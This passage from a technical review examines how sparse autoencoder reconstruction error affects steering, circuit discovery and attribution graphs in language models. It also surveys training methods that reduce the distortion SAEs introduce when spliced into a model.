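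The way the steering strength is chosen can also inflate a method's score. Wu and colleagues chose the strength on half of the instructions and measured performance on the other half. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) also steers by addition, but reports each latent's highest score at any tested strength. Part of such a score can be luck, because the best of several noisy ratings tends to be too high.

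Jørgensen and Hansen call steering "controlled damage" and consider it more useful for research than for deployed systems. If steering with a latent reliably makes the model write about baseball, that is causal evidence for labelling the latent "baseball", even if the writing gets worse. The rating for including the concept is better evidence for such a label than the overall score, and on that rating Jørgensen and Hansen's selected latents did almost as well as prompting.

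### A null result in clinical triage

Basu and colleagues tested whether steering could make a model recognise medical emergencies it had missed. Of their 400 cases, 144 were hazards. Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct detected 65 of these and missed 79. A simple classifier trained on the model's activations separated hazardous from harmless cases almost perfectly, so the activations contained the relevant information.

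Basu and colleagues trained an SAE with 16,384 latents on layer 14 and found 3,695 latents associated with hazards. They then clamped the 20 most relevant ones to their average value in correctly detected hazards, or to twice that value. Neither edit corrected any missed hazards or disrupted any correct detections. Clamping random latents had no effect either. They conclude that later layers compensate for a change at a single layer.

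They say they reconstructed the residual stream through the SAE's decoder, but not whether they added the reconstruction error back, and they report no control run with the SAE inserted but no edit. If they dropped the error, the SAE must have preserved every verdict even though it was trained on only 62,662 activations, all from the same 400 cases. This is possible, because an average of 1,455 latents were active per token, which may have made the reconstruction very accurate. If they kept the error, the null result concerns only the edit.

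The edit may have been too weak. Twice a latent's average is far below the values Templeton and colleagues typically needed, which often exceeded the latent's maximum. Strength also mattered in another part of the clinical study, where Basu and colleagues computed a direction from the difference between detected and missed hazards and added it to a later layer. At a strength of 1, this corrected five missed hazards and disrupted five correct detections, while at 10 it corrected 19 and disrupted four.

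A coding mistake could also produce no change in any of the three SAE conditions, if it kept the edited activations from reaching the later layers. Researchers could easily test for this by clamping a latent to 100 times its maximum. If the model still gave the same answers, the edit was probably not taking effect. If the answers turned to nonsense, the code was working, and the researchers could look for a useful strength in between. Without such a test, they can't conclude that the later layers compensated for the edit, or that the hazard latents have no influence on the model's answers.

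## Do circuits built from SAE features depend on the error terms?

In the experiments published so far, circuits built from SAE features do depend on the error terms, especially those in the residual stream. A circuit is a subset of a model's components and the connections between them that researchers propose as the explanation of one behaviour. Researchers who build a circuit from SAE features must either keep the error terms, which leaves an unexplained component in the explanation, or drop them, which changes the model's behaviour.

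### Error nodes in sparse feature circuits

Marks and colleagues trained SAEs on the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream at every layer of Pythia-70M. They used the identity x = x̂ + e to describe the model as a network in which each latent at each token position is a node, and so is each error term. An error node has no label and counts as a single node, although it contains 512 numbers.

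Their main test was subject-verb agreement. They used pairs of prompts that differ only in the number of the subject, such as "The teacher" and "The teachers", and a score m that compares the two verb forms, such as the log probability of "are" minus that of "is". They build a circuit in four steps:

1. Run both prompts and record the value of every node.
2. Estimate how much m would change on the first prompt if a node took its value from the second.
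3. Keep the nodes whose estimated effect, positive or negative, is above a threshold, and select the connections between them in a similar way.
4. Set all other nodes to their average values over the dataset and measure how well the model still does the task.

Measuring the effects exactly would take a separate run for every node. Marks and colleagues approximate them with gradients, which give the rate at which m changes with each node:

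effect ≈ (gradient of m at the node) · (value on second prompt − value on first prompt)

This underestimates some effects in the early layers, so they average the gradient over ten points between the two values.

In the toy case, suppose the gradient of m with respect to the activation is (0, 1, 0.5). The second latent, with direction (0, 0.6, 0.8), rises from 2 on the first prompt to 3 on the second, so its effect is 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 1. If the error changes from (0, 0.8, −0.6) to (0, 1.6, −1.2), its effect is 0.8 × 1 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.5. Both effects exceed a threshold of 0.1, so both nodes enter the circuit, and a third of the total effect comes from the error node, which nobody can interpret.

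The result of the last step is the circuit's faithfulness:

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) ÷ (m(M) − m(∅))

Here m(M) is the average score of the full model, m(C) is the score with everything outside the circuit ablated, and m(∅) is the score with every node ablated. If these are 3, 2.5 and 0.5, the circuit's faithfulness is (2.5 − 0.5) ÷ (3 − 0.5) = 0.8. Marks and colleagues ablate only in layer 2 and later, because components in earlier layers mostly respond to particular words and the test sentences contain different words.

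### What happens without the error nodes

SAE feature circuits with fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of Pythia-70M's performance on subject-verb agreement, while a circuit of neurons needed about 1,500 to account for half of it. Marks and colleagues point out that this comparison is unfair if the small circuits contain error nodes, since one error node can contribute as much as many neurons. They therefore measured faithfulness again with the error nodes removed.

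Removing the residual-stream error nodes severely disrupted the model and limited how well a circuit of any size could perform. Removing the attention and MLP error nodes did less harm. This is consistent with results from Gemma 2, where residual-stream SAEs raised the loss more. The effects of removing errors at several layers can also build up.

The method replaces a removed error with its average over the dataset, so later layers receive the SAE's reconstruction x̂ plus a constant. This removes only the part of the error that varies from prompt to prompt, so the damage can't come from losing a fixed offset that the SAE fails to reproduce.

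In *RelP*, Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) found the same difference between the residual stream and the other two locations. They estimated the effects of nodes with a different method, which needs one backward pass instead of ten steps. However, they used the same model, the same SAEs and three of the same sentence types, so their result mainly shows that the finding does not depend on how researchers select the nodes.

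When Marks and colleagues ablated only a few latents from a circuit and left all the error nodes in place, the model lost its ability to do the task, so the error nodes could not make up for the missing latents. In Pythia-70M, subject-verb agreement seems to need both the latents and the residual-stream errors. Marks and colleagues also noticed that error nodes accounted for a smaller share of the total effect in circuits built with better SAEs, and they suggest that this share could measure SAE quality.

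### Agreement in Gemma 2 2B

Researchers later studied the error nodes more closely in Gemma 2 2B, using the Gemma Scope SAEs. Their prompts had a relative clause between the subject and the verb, as in "The girls that the assistants hate", where the next word should be a plural verb such as "go". They too found that ablating the residual-stream error nodes did far more damage than ablating the other error nodes.

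They first had to deal with a problem in the faithfulness score, which they calculated for each prompt and then averaged. On prompts where the full model has little preference for either verb form, m(M) is close to m(∅), so the formula divides by a number near zero. For instance, if m(M) is 0.6, m(∅) is 0.5 and m(C) is 0.9, the faithfulness is 0.4 ÷ 0.1 = 4. A few such prompts can dominate the average.

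The researchers therefore kept only prompts with an m(M) above 4, where the model gives the correct verb form at least 55 times the probability of the wrong one. This left 16,433 of 50,538 prompts. The average faithfulness of one circuit with about 1,000 nodes fell from 0.833 to 0.526. The average was also misleading because the circuit worked well on about half of the remaining prompts and failed almost completely on the rest.

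On the filtered prompts, they ablated the residual-stream error nodes at the last token in every layer except the final two. Faithfulness fell to 0.13, even though they had ablated no latents. They then kept the errors ablated but restored the most important latents in a few layers to their values in the intact model. Restoring about 25 latents in each of layers 18 and 19 raised faithfulness to between 0.75 and 0.85, depending on the details of the ablation. Restoring latents in layers 16 and 17 alone had little effect.

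The model therefore seems to need the earlier errors to compute a modest number of latents around layer 18. This agrees with the circuit that Marks and colleagues found for the same task in this model, in which attention brings the subject's number to the last token at about layer 16. It also agrees with a test of shorter ranges of layers, in which ablating the errors in layers 11 to 18 lowered faithfulness to about 0.3, but ablating them in a few adjacent early layers had only a mild effect.

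The restoration experiment does not show what the errors contain, because the restored values come from a run of the intact model and so already include the effects of the errors. They would repair the damage equally well if the errors held missing concepts, half-finished calculations or something that merely kept the intervening layers working normally. A failure to restore performance would have counted strongly against the researchers' hypothesis, but the success is also consistent with other explanations.

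### What the error nodes might contribute

The simplest explanation is that the errors contain features the SAEs have not learned. The researchers found this unsatisfying because the error nodes form a chain, each strongly connected to the next and only weakly to the latents in the same layers. If the same feature runs along the whole chain, about a dozen SAEs in a row must have failed to learn it, although agreement is one of the most common patterns in English. This would be less surprising if SAEs trained in the same way miss the same features. Engels and colleagues found that small and large SAEs at the same layer reconstruct the same tokens poorly.

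The researchers preferred the idea that the model builds some features gradually over several layers. In this view, each layer adds part of the final direction to the residual stream, and the partial sums are not features in their own right, so an SAE at an intermediate layer has no latent for them. The feature becomes visible only when it is complete, in this case at about layer 18. To test this, they tried to train crosscoders, which learn one set of latents for several layers at once, but the test failed because too many of the latents were never active.

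They also considered whether the errors might contain older versions of features that the model learned early in training and later replaced with better ones. Ablating the errors seems to do too much damage for this explanation, since removing the old versions should do little harm while their replacements still work.

A reader suggested a more mundane explanation, that the errors might contain nothing of interest but removing them pushes the activations outside the range that later layers can handle. The researchers replied that an error node has an effect of its own. When they replaced it with the error from the matching sentence, whose subject has the other grammatical number, the model's prediction moved towards the other verb form. An error that only kept activations within their normal range should not favour one verb form over the other. The reader agreed that this made the mundane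 explanation much weaker, but thought both explanations could be partly true.

That seems the fairest reading of the evidence. Swapping errors shows that they carry information about the subject, but not how much of the fall to 0.13 comes from losing that information. The reader proposed testing this by restoring the linear and nonlinear parts of the error separately, since the linear part is more likely to contain features the SAE did not learn.

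The comparison with zero ablation gives mixed evidence. Setting the errors to zero should push activations further out of range than setting them to their averages, and it was more harmful over short ranges of layers. But when the researchers also restored 100 latents per layer in layers 16 to 19, faithfulness returned to 1.0, better than with average errors. They had no explanation for this.

### Replacement models and attribution graphs

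Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe Anthropic's method, which replaces SAEs with transcoders, the similar networks that predict an MLP's output from its input. In their cross-layer version, a latent reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones. With a(k) for the latents at layer k and W(k→l) for their decoder directions at layer l, the predicted MLP output is

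ŷ(l) = W(1→l) a(1) + W(2→l) a(2) + … + W(l→l) a(l)

A transcoder's error is y − ŷ, the part of an MLP's output that the latents fail to predict. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) warns that comparisons between circuits must distinguish this from an SAE's error. Transcoders do not replace the residual stream or attention, so a graph with small transcoder errors is not necessarily more complete than a circuit with large residual-stream errors.

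Replacing all of a model's MLPs with transcoders produces a replacement model that can run on any text. The largest one for an 18-layer research model had 10 million latents and an average reconstruction error of about 11.5%. Its most likely next token matched the original model's on 50% of test prompts. The test used only prompts that the original model completed correctly with a confidence below 80%, so agreement on ordinary text is probably higher. Even so, a researcher explaining the replacement model's prediction would often be explaining a different token from the one the original model predicts.

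Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a local replacement model for each prompt they study. They run the original model on the prompt and record the error at every layer and token position, the attention patterns, and the factors by which the model rescales its activations. They then add the errors to the transcoders' outputs as constants and fix the attention patterns and scaling factors at their recorded values. This makes all the activations and predictions match the original model's exactly.

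The match holds only for that prompt because a different input produces different errors, as *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out. It can also fail on the same prompt after an edit. Suppose an MLP outputs 5 and the transcoder predicts 4, so the error is 1. If an edit halves the transcoder's latents, the local model outputs 2 + 1 = 3. The real MLP might output 2.5 after the corresponding change, or some other value. The local model is built to match exactly on the unedited prompt, so that match is no evidence that the latents follow the original computation.

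Freezing the attention patterns and rescaling factors makes the direct effect of one latent on another linear. Researchers can then draw an attribution graph, with nodes for the input tokens, active latents, errors and possible next tokens. The connections into a latent add up to its value before the threshold is applied. Error nodes have outgoing connections but no incoming ones, so researchers cannot trace an answer back past an error node.

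### How much influence comes from error nodes

Ameisen and colleagues summarise the problem with two scores. Both use the absolute strength of each connection, scaled so that the connections into each node sum to 1. The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that can be traced back to the input tokens through latents. The rest starts at error nodes. The completeness score is the share of each node's direct input that does not come from error nodes, averaged over nodes, weighted by their influence on the output.

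Suppose the output gets 80% of its input from one latent and 20% from an error node, and the latent gets 75% of its input from the tokens and 25% from another error node. The replacement score is 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6. For the completeness score, the output has a weight of 1 and the latent a weight of 0.8:

(1 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.75) ÷ (1 + 0.8) = 0.78

The completeness score gives credit for paths that are mostly explained, while the replacement score counts only influence along paths that contain no error nodes.

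For the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the 18-layer model completes with "telephone", the scores were:

| Replacement | Completeness | Replacement score | Influence from error nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer transcoder | 0.80 | 0.61 | 39% |
| Separate transcoder for each layer | 0.78 | 0.37 | 63% |

The two graphs are almost equally complete at each step, but much more of the influence in the second graph begins at error nodes. Longer paths can explain most of the difference. On another prompt, the average path had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with separate transcoders. If latents supply the same share of the input at every step, the expected replacement scores are 0.80^2.3 = 0.60 and 0.78^3.7 = 0.40, close to the scores in the table. A small error at each step can therefore leave most of the influence along a long path unexplained.

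The graphs people look at leave out more than this, because a full graph can have millions of connections and researchers remove the less important nodes. When Ameisen and colleagues count the removed nodes as errors, one graph has a completeness of 0.87 with 236 nodes, but 0.70 with the 55 nodes kept at their default setting. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) applies the two scores more strictly, counting only latents that belong to a labelled group in the simplified graph.

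Error nodes can be so common that they hide the parts of a circuit that would be most useful to explain. Ameisen and colleagues scrambled the letters in a request for malware, and Claude 3.5 Haiku refused it. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace what had activated the latents for refusal. They think there were so many error nodes because the text was very unlike the transcoder's training data. Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and their co-authors reviewed attempts by several organisations to reproduce the method on smaller open models, and report that in many cases there were too many error nodes to trace the important circuits.

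Neither score covers attention. The local model uses the original attention patterns, so their effect is exact, but the graph does not explain them. A graph with few error nodes can therefore still omit the main step in a computation. When Claude 3.5 Haiku answered "B" to a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced the "B" back to the letter in the question. It did not show how the model had recognised 1945 as the right answer, because that step worked through attention.

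### Testing the graphs in the original model

Agreement on the prompt is guaranteed, so Ameisen and colleagues test their graphs by editing latents in the original model. In one case study, Claude 3.5 Haiku completed "36+59=" with 95. The graph contained one path for the last digit and another for the approximate size of the sum. When they reversed the sign of the latents for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98, which has the right tens digit and the last digit of 9 + 9. Reversing the sign of the latents for a number ending in 9 gave 91, which does not fit that pattern, so they warn against over-interpreting the exact numbers.

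For a broader test, the researchers ablated every latent in the graphs for 20 prompts, one at a time, and measured the change in later latents. The rank correlation between these changes and the influence predicted by the graphs was 0.72, which is good evidence that the graphs usually identify which latents affect which others. But the researchers kept the attention patterns frozen in the original model during these ablations, so the test could not detect effects that occur through changes in attention.

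Some of the agreement is also almost automatic, because with attention frozen, a latent's direct effect on the next latent in a graph is a fixed linear calculation. Only the indirect effects further along the path really test the graph, and these were harder to predict. One layer after an edit, the changes in the local model and the original model had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The differences then grew considerably from layer to layer, and larger transcoders were slightly worse at predicting the direction of the changes.

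Ameisen and colleagues also had to make surprisingly strong edits. Setting latents to zero often didn't change the output, so they usually set the latents to negative values. They suspect their edits capture only part of each mechanism. Holding the error terms constant could contribute to this, as it can when researchers steer with SAE latents.

### The choice between exactness and explanation

A circuit that includes error nodes reproduces the model's behaviour but explains only part of it. Removing the error nodes makes every remaining part at least a candidate for interpretation, but the circuit then belongs to a model that behaves differently. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) similarly notes that a local replacement model's exact agreement with the original relies partly on whatever computation the error nodes perform.

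In the Gemma 2 2B experiment, the full set of latents with the errors in place has a faithfulness of 1 by definition, whatever the quality of the latents. When most of the last-token errors are removed, faithfulness falls to 0.13. This probably makes the latents look worse than they are, since some of the damage may come from feeding later layers unfamiliar activations. If a paper gives only the faithfulness of a circuit with its error nodes, readers can't tell how much the labelled latents contribute.

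Making a replacement model behave more like the original doesn't necessarily reduce its dependence on error nodes. The review by Lindsey and colleagues describes an experiment in which further training GPT-2 transcoders lowered the KL divergence of the full replacement model from 0.33 to 0.20, but the fraction of variance unexplained hardly changed and the replacement score fell slightly, from 0.723 to 0.705. Adding a direct linear connection to each transcoder reduced the reconstruction error without improving the replacement score. The experimenters think the new connections may pass on errors from earlier layers.

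In *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026) connect SAE latents without splicing anything into the model or using error nodes. They record the latents while the original model runs, then use sparse linear regression to predict later latents from earlier ones. Whatever the regression cannot predict, including the effect of the SAE's errors, goes into a residual term that the circuit diagram does not show. The connections are statistical, and they say they aim to find which components depend on which, not to measure causal effects.

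### Circuits made of neurons

Using neurons avoids reconstruction error because an MLP's output is exactly the sum of each neuron's value times its output direction, plus a constant, which leaves no remainder for an error node. Most researchers had set neurons aside because individual neurons are hard to interpret and because circuits seemed to need many more neurons than SAE latents, as in the comparison between 100 latents and 1,500 neurons.

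*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that this comparison used the wrong units. Earlier studies treated each number in an MLP's output as a neuron, but the MLP's last linear map mixes the real neurons together to produce that output. In Llama 3.1 8B, circuits made of the neurons before that map were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of MLP outputs. With the better method for estimating effects used in *RelP*, a circuit of about 200 neurons was nearly perfectly faithful on subject-verb agreement. Ablating those neurons removed nearly all of the model's ability to do the task.

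Arora and colleagues' neuron circuits were about as small and faithful as circuits made from SAE latents on MLP outputs, even though the SAE circuits could include error nodes. They use a simplified model to estimate which neurons matter, but measure faithfulness in the original model. Their test still alters the model, as inserting an SAE does, because they ablate the neurons outside the circuit. But they know exactly which neurons they have removed and can restore them one by one.

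Circuits built from MLP neurons are harder to read, however. Arora and colleagues traced how Llama 3.1 8B Instruct names the capital of the state containing Dallas. They excluded 12 neurons from all their circuits by hand, and their method then found 257 important ones. They picked out 23 of these with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing a group's values altered the model's top answer in the expected way for every group except "state". The other 234 neurons are real parts of the model with known values, but the explanation doesn't use them. Arora and colleagues say that such circuits still contain too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and that researchers need better ways of grouping and describing them. Circuits made only of MLP neurons also leave attention unexplained.

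Neuron circuits may also vary too much between examples to describe a task as a whole. For six tasks and five models, Li and Subramani built each example's circuit from the 10% of neurons with the largest estimated effects. Neurons that appeared in at least half of a task's examples made up only about 4% of a typical example's circuit, compared with roughly 80–90% when the units were whole attention heads and MLP layers. However, the neurons were more specific to their task than the heads and layers were. Ablating a task's own neurons reduced performance on that task far more than ablating another task's, whereas with whole heads and layers it made little difference which task's circuit they removed.

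This contradicts Arora and colleagues' result less than it appears to. The models have between 229,000 and 350,000 MLP neurons, so 4% of the top 10% is roughly 900 to 1,400 neurons, more than enough to contain a shared circuit of 200. Most of the neurons that differ between examples may contribute little. The agreement test also used sentences built from a few templates, which makes it easier for one circuit to fit them all. The inconsistency isn't clearly a reason to return to SAE features, since Li and Subramani found preliminary evidence that circuits made of learned features aren't both consistent and specific either.

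## Can the distortion be trained away?

Training can remove part of the distortion. The most effective methods remove roughly half of the rise in loss that an ordinary SAE causes. Some methods change the SAE's training objective or its encoder, some let part of the activation bypass the SAE, and one changes the language model. A lower loss does not always mean that the spliced model works more like the original, so it matters how each method lowers the loss.

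### Training on the model's output

An ordinary SAE learns to copy the activation. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, train it on the model's predictions instead. They splice the SAE into a language model with frozen weights, run the remaining layers, and adjust the SAE to minimise

loss = KL + φ × (sum of the latent values)

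Here φ sets the weight of the sparsity penalty. Nothing in this end-to-end objective requires x̂ to be close to x.

The argument for training the distortion away is that squared error rewards an SAE for reproducing whatever varies most, even if the model hardly uses it. Braun and colleagues found an example at layer 10 of GPT-2 small, where the activation's component along the direction of greatest variance barely matters after the first token of a text. Replacing this component with the one from another text caused a KL divergence of only 0.01, yet an ordinary SAE still reproduced it faithfully. A cluster of latents pointing partly away from that direction contained 593 from the ordinary SAE and only two from an SAE trained on the model's output.

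On the residual stream before layer 6, end-to-end SAEs raised the loss less than 45% as much as ordinary SAEs with the same L0. With about 40 active latents, for example, the loss rose by 0.099 with end-to-end SAEs and by 0.228 with ordinary ones. End-to-end SAEs took 2 to 3.5 times as long to train, but ordinary SAEs did not catch up when Braun and colleagues doubled the training data or added two thirds more latents.

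### The same prediction by a different route

A model can reach the same prediction in more than one way. Suppose the score for the next word is the sum of contributions from two later layers, and on some text these are 3 and 1. A reconstruction that changes them to 0 and 4 leaves the score at 4, so the KL divergence is zero. A researcher who traced the prediction in the spliced model would attribute the whole score to the second layer, although the first layer contributes 3 of the 4 points in the original model.

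Braun and colleagues had foreseen this problem and also trained SAEs with an added term for the later layers:

loss = KL + φ × (sum of the latent values) + β × Σ ‖x̂(k) − x(k)‖²

Here x(k) is the original model's activation at a later layer k, x̂(k) is the activation there in the spliced model, and β sets the weight of the new term. If the two contributions in the example are two numbers in a later activation, the squared distance is 3² + 3² = 18, so the loss now penalises the detour.

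The results suggest the worry was justified. Without the added term, activations at later layers were much further from the originals than with an ordinary SAE that caused the same rise in loss. Two end-to-end SAEs trained from different random seeds also learned quite different latents, which suggests that many sets of latents can produce nearly the same predictions. With the added term, later activations were about as close to the originals as with an ordinary SAE, and the latents were similar across runs. Loss rose by 0.124 with 37 active latents, so most of the improvement remained.

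Even these SAEs reconstruct the activation badly at their own layer. The model rescales the residual stream before each layer uses it, so a reconstruction can be much shorter than the original activation and still work. After the first token, the layer-6 reconstructions were on average 92% as long as the original activations for an ordinary SAE, 56% for an end-to-end SAE trained with the later-layer term, and 31% for one trained without it. In the last case, the error term must be at least 69% as long as the activation on average. An end-to-end SAE is therefore a poor choice for experiments that add the error back, because most of the activation would pass through unexplained.

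A lower loss also does not show that the latents have more influence. In GPT-2 small, Lee and Heimersheim found that end-to-end latents affected the output no more strongly than ordinary ones. They suggest that end-to-end training exploits parts of activation space that the model's own activations do not normally occupy. This fits their finding that the errors of such SAEs have little effect on the output until they reach a considerable length, when the effect rises suddenly. A small effect from these errors is therefore not evidence that the SAE has found the features the model uses.

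### A short fine-tune at the end

End-to-end training takes a lot of compute because it needs the whole language model at every step. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (Karvonen, 2025) gives an example with six SAEs on a middle layer. The extra passes through the model take four times as much compute as collecting activations. The model must also run to the end instead of stopping halfway, which doubles the compute, and the six SAEs cannot share one set of stored activations, which multiplies it by six. In total, running the language model takes up to 48 times as much compute.

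Karvonen's alternative is to train on squared error as usual and bring in the KL divergence only for the last 25 million tokens, which is 0.5–10% of a typical training run:

loss = ½ (‖x − x̂‖² + α × KL)

For each batch, the method sets α to the squared error divided by the KL divergence, which makes the weighted KL term equal to the squared error. If the squared error is 2 and the KL divergence is 0.01, α is 200 and the total is ½ (2 + 2) = 2, the same as before the switch. Any sparsity penalty therefore keeps its relative weight and does not need retuning.

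This reduced the rise in loss by 20–50% in tests on Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B. On Gemma 2 2B, it matched or beat full end-to-end training with 40, 80 or 160 active latents and took about half the time. It did worse with 20 active latents, apparently because 25 million tokens were too few. With 160, full end-to-end training was no better than ordinary training, so the benefit of an output-based objective depends on how sparse the code is.

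The fine-tune keeps the squared-error term at the SAE's own layer, unlike the objectives of Braun and colleagues. This should limit how far the reconstruction can drift from the activation, although the later layers could still compute the output differently. Karvonen also found that combining squared error with KL divergence worked better than KL divergence alone.

Fine-tuning had mixed effects on other uses of the SAE. On SAEBench, fine-tuned ReLU SAEs became better at representing a concept with a single latent and at changing one attribute of a subject, such as a city's location, without changing others. They became worse at removing a misleading attribute from a classifier. Karvonen expects the method to help most with circuit analysis, by reducing the influence of error nodes.

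### Choosing latents by their effect

Gradients can also tell an SAE which latents to use. Olmo, Wilson and colleagues (2024), in *Features that Make a Difference*, keep squared error as the training loss but change how a TopK SAE selects its active latents. Instead of going by the value z alone, their gradient SAE ranks each latent by

z + β z |d · g|

where d is the latent's decoder direction and g is the gradient of the language model's loss with respect to the activation. The product d · g estimates how quickly the loss would change along that direction. Suppose two latents have values of 3 and 2, and β |d · g| is 0.1 for the first and 2 for the second. Their scores are 3.3 and 6, so the weaker latent wins because the model's output is more sensitive to it.

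Olmo and colleagues use gradients because changes of the same length to an activation can differ in effect by a factor of up to 1,000, depending on their direction. For fairly small changes, the gradient predicted the effect much better than the length of the change did, especially in later layers.

At layer 7 of GPT-2 small, gradient SAEs reconstructed activations about as well as TopK SAEs and raised the loss only slightly less. The difference appeared mainly when many latents were active. Gradient SAEs were much better for steering. Adding a gradient SAE latent's direction to the activation raised the probability of the tokens associated with that latent more than five times as much, on average, as doing the same with a TopK SAE, and affected other tokens less. The average was higher because fewer of the gradient SAE's latents had almost no effect; the strongest latents in the two SAEs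 were about equally effective.

The method needs a backward pass through the model to obtain g. As defined, it also needs the true next token, because it uses the gradient of the loss on that token. Encoding a new text this way therefore means choosing the latents partly based on the next token, which the language model doesn't have when predicting it.

### Preserving what a linear readout can recover

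A different objective is to preserve the information that a simple classifier could read from the activations. Deshpande (2026), in *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders*, starts from ridge regression, which fits a linear readout while penalising large weights. For a matrix X whose rows are n activations, the matrix

K = X (XᵀX + nλI)⁻¹ Xᵀ

turns any list of target values into the best readout's predictions of them, with λ setting the size of the penalty. Computing the same matrix from the reconstructions gives K̂. The training loss adds the difference between the two sets of predictions to the usual squared error.

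In a simplified version without sparsity, dropping a direction whose total squared size in the data is s raises the squared error by s, but raises the readout penalty by only (s/(s + nλ))². With nλ = 1, the penalty is 0.98 for a direction with s = 100 and 0.25 for one with s = 1. The larger direction therefore counts about four times as much under the readout penalty, compared with 100 times as much under squared error.

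Deshpande trained three pairs of SAEs on the residual stream after layer 8 of GPT-2 small. Within each pair, the SAE trained with the new objective reduced the distortion of refitted readouts by 10.6–11.4% relative to the other SAE, with almost the same reconstruction error and number of active latents. Each training step took 21% longer, not counting the time to run the language model. The reduction was an average over many possible targets, and about 9% of random targets became clearly harder to predict.

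The guarantee covers readouts that a researcher refits on the reconstructions, but the language model's own later layers are not refitted. If a reconstruction swapped the first two numbers in every activation, a refitted readout could swap its weights to match and predict as well as before. In the toy case, (4, 2, 1) would become (2, 4, 1), and a later layer that responds only to the first number would get 2 instead of 4. The squared-error term is meant to prevent such changes, but it does not guarantee that the later layers will work as before.

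In behavioural tests on web text, the new SAEs caused 1–3% less KL divergence than their ordinary counterparts. But on a task where the model has to work out which of two people receives something, they lowered accuracy by 0.9–2.4 percentage points more than the ordinary SAEs did. The unaltered model got 99.7% of these prompts right. An SAE that keeps more information available to new classifiers can therefore still be worse for one of the model's existing abilities.

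### Searching for a better code

Another remedy keeps the decoder but replaces the encoder with gradient pursuit, a greedy search that Engels and colleagues tried on SAEs for Gemma 2 9B. At each step, the search adds the latent whose direction best matches the part of the activation not yet reconstructed, then adjusts the values of all the latents chosen so far. It stops when it reaches the allowed number of latents.

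In the earlier example with three directions 120 degrees apart, the encoder activated only the latent for (0, 1), which left (0.17, 0) unexplained. A greedy search also starts with that latent, but then adds the one for (0.87, −0.5), which best matches the remainder. Fitting both values together gives 0.4 and 0.2, which reproduce the activation exactly.

In Gemma 2 9B, the search cut the total error by only 3–5% and hardly changed the nonlinear part, so a better encoder for the same dictionary seems to offer little. For every activation, the search also needs a step for each active latent, whereas the ordinary encoder needs only one pass. Training the decoder together with a better search might reduce the error more.

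### A separate channel for the dominant direction

Another approach is to spare the SAE the part of the activation that it handles worst. *ReSAE* does this for whatever an earlier layer can predict. Delisle and Tan do it for the single direction along which massive activations put most of the variance. With v for that direction, at length 1, and x̄ for the average activation, the SAE receives only

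(x − x̄) − (v · (x − x̄)) v

After decoding, the method adds back the removed component and the average, x̄. For example, if v = (1, 0, 0) and x − x̄ = (50, 2, 1), the SAE has to reconstruct only (0, 2, 1), and the method adds back the 50 unchanged.

Delisle and Tan measured the effect on the language model's loss as well as on reconstruction. The error figures below cover only the variance outside the removed direction:

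| Model | Reduction in error | Rise in loss | Reduction in rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2.2% | 0.081 → 0.074 | 8.3% |
| Pythia-70M | 0.9% | 0.176 → 0.175 | 0.6% |
| Pythia-160M | 1.4% | 0.159 → 0.147 | 7.8% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 1.6% | 0.108 → 0.097 | 10.4% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 1.9% | 0.238 → 0.213 | 10.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.9% | 0.089 → 0.086 | 3.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 33.9% | 0.115 → 0.065 | 43.8% |
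| Gemma 2 2B | 1.2% | 0.089 → 0.084 | 4.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.8% | 0.080 → 0.078 | 2.8% |

The loss figures come from about 18,000 predictions and one training run of each kind per model, so the smallest differences may not be reliable. Qwen-2.5-7B clearly benefited most. Two thirds of its improvement in reconstruction came from the 1.9% of tokens with massive activations.

The comparison slightly favours the bypass because it has a separate component in addition to its 64 active latents. With 63 active latents, the bypass kept 99.4% of the reconstruction improvement in Qwen-2.5-7B and 68–80% in three other models.

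The bypass also makes the most important latents more reproducible. Delisle and Tan ranked latents by how much the loss rose when each was set to zero, then checked whether the top 50 reappeared in SAEs trained from other starting points. In seven models with a strongly dominant direction, the bypass raised the share that reappeared from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. Leaving latents aligned with the dominant direction out of an existing SAE's ranking worked almost as well. Researchers who only need a reliable ranking can do this instead of retraining, but filtering the ranking doesn't change the loss.

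The component that bypasses the SAE remains unexplained. It works like an error term confined to one direction, and it carries a signal that the model uses to direct attention. Bypassing the SAE loses little interpretability, since the component is one number per token instead of a whole vector, but any part of a computation that depends on that number will be missing from the latents.

### Adapting the language model to the SAE

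Chen and colleagues leave the SAE as it is and fine-tune the language model around it. They use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps each original weight matrix W and adds a small trainable correction:

W x → W x + A B x

A has only a few columns, and B has the same number of rows. This number is called the rank. If W is a square matrix with 2,304 rows, it contains 5.3 million numbers, while a correction of rank 64 has about 295,000 trainable numbers. Training adjusts only these corrections to minimise the KL divergence between the original model's predictions and those of the adapted model with the SAE inserted.

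With Gemma Scope SAEs, Chen and colleagues removed 30–55% of the rise in loss by adapting the layers after the SAE, using 15 million tokens of training. The remaining rise was between 0.01 and 0.17, depending on the model and the SAE. They left the earlier layers unchanged because these SAEs have no fixed limit on the number of active latents, so changing those layers could have altered how many were active. With TopK SAEs, which limit that number, they could adapt every layer.

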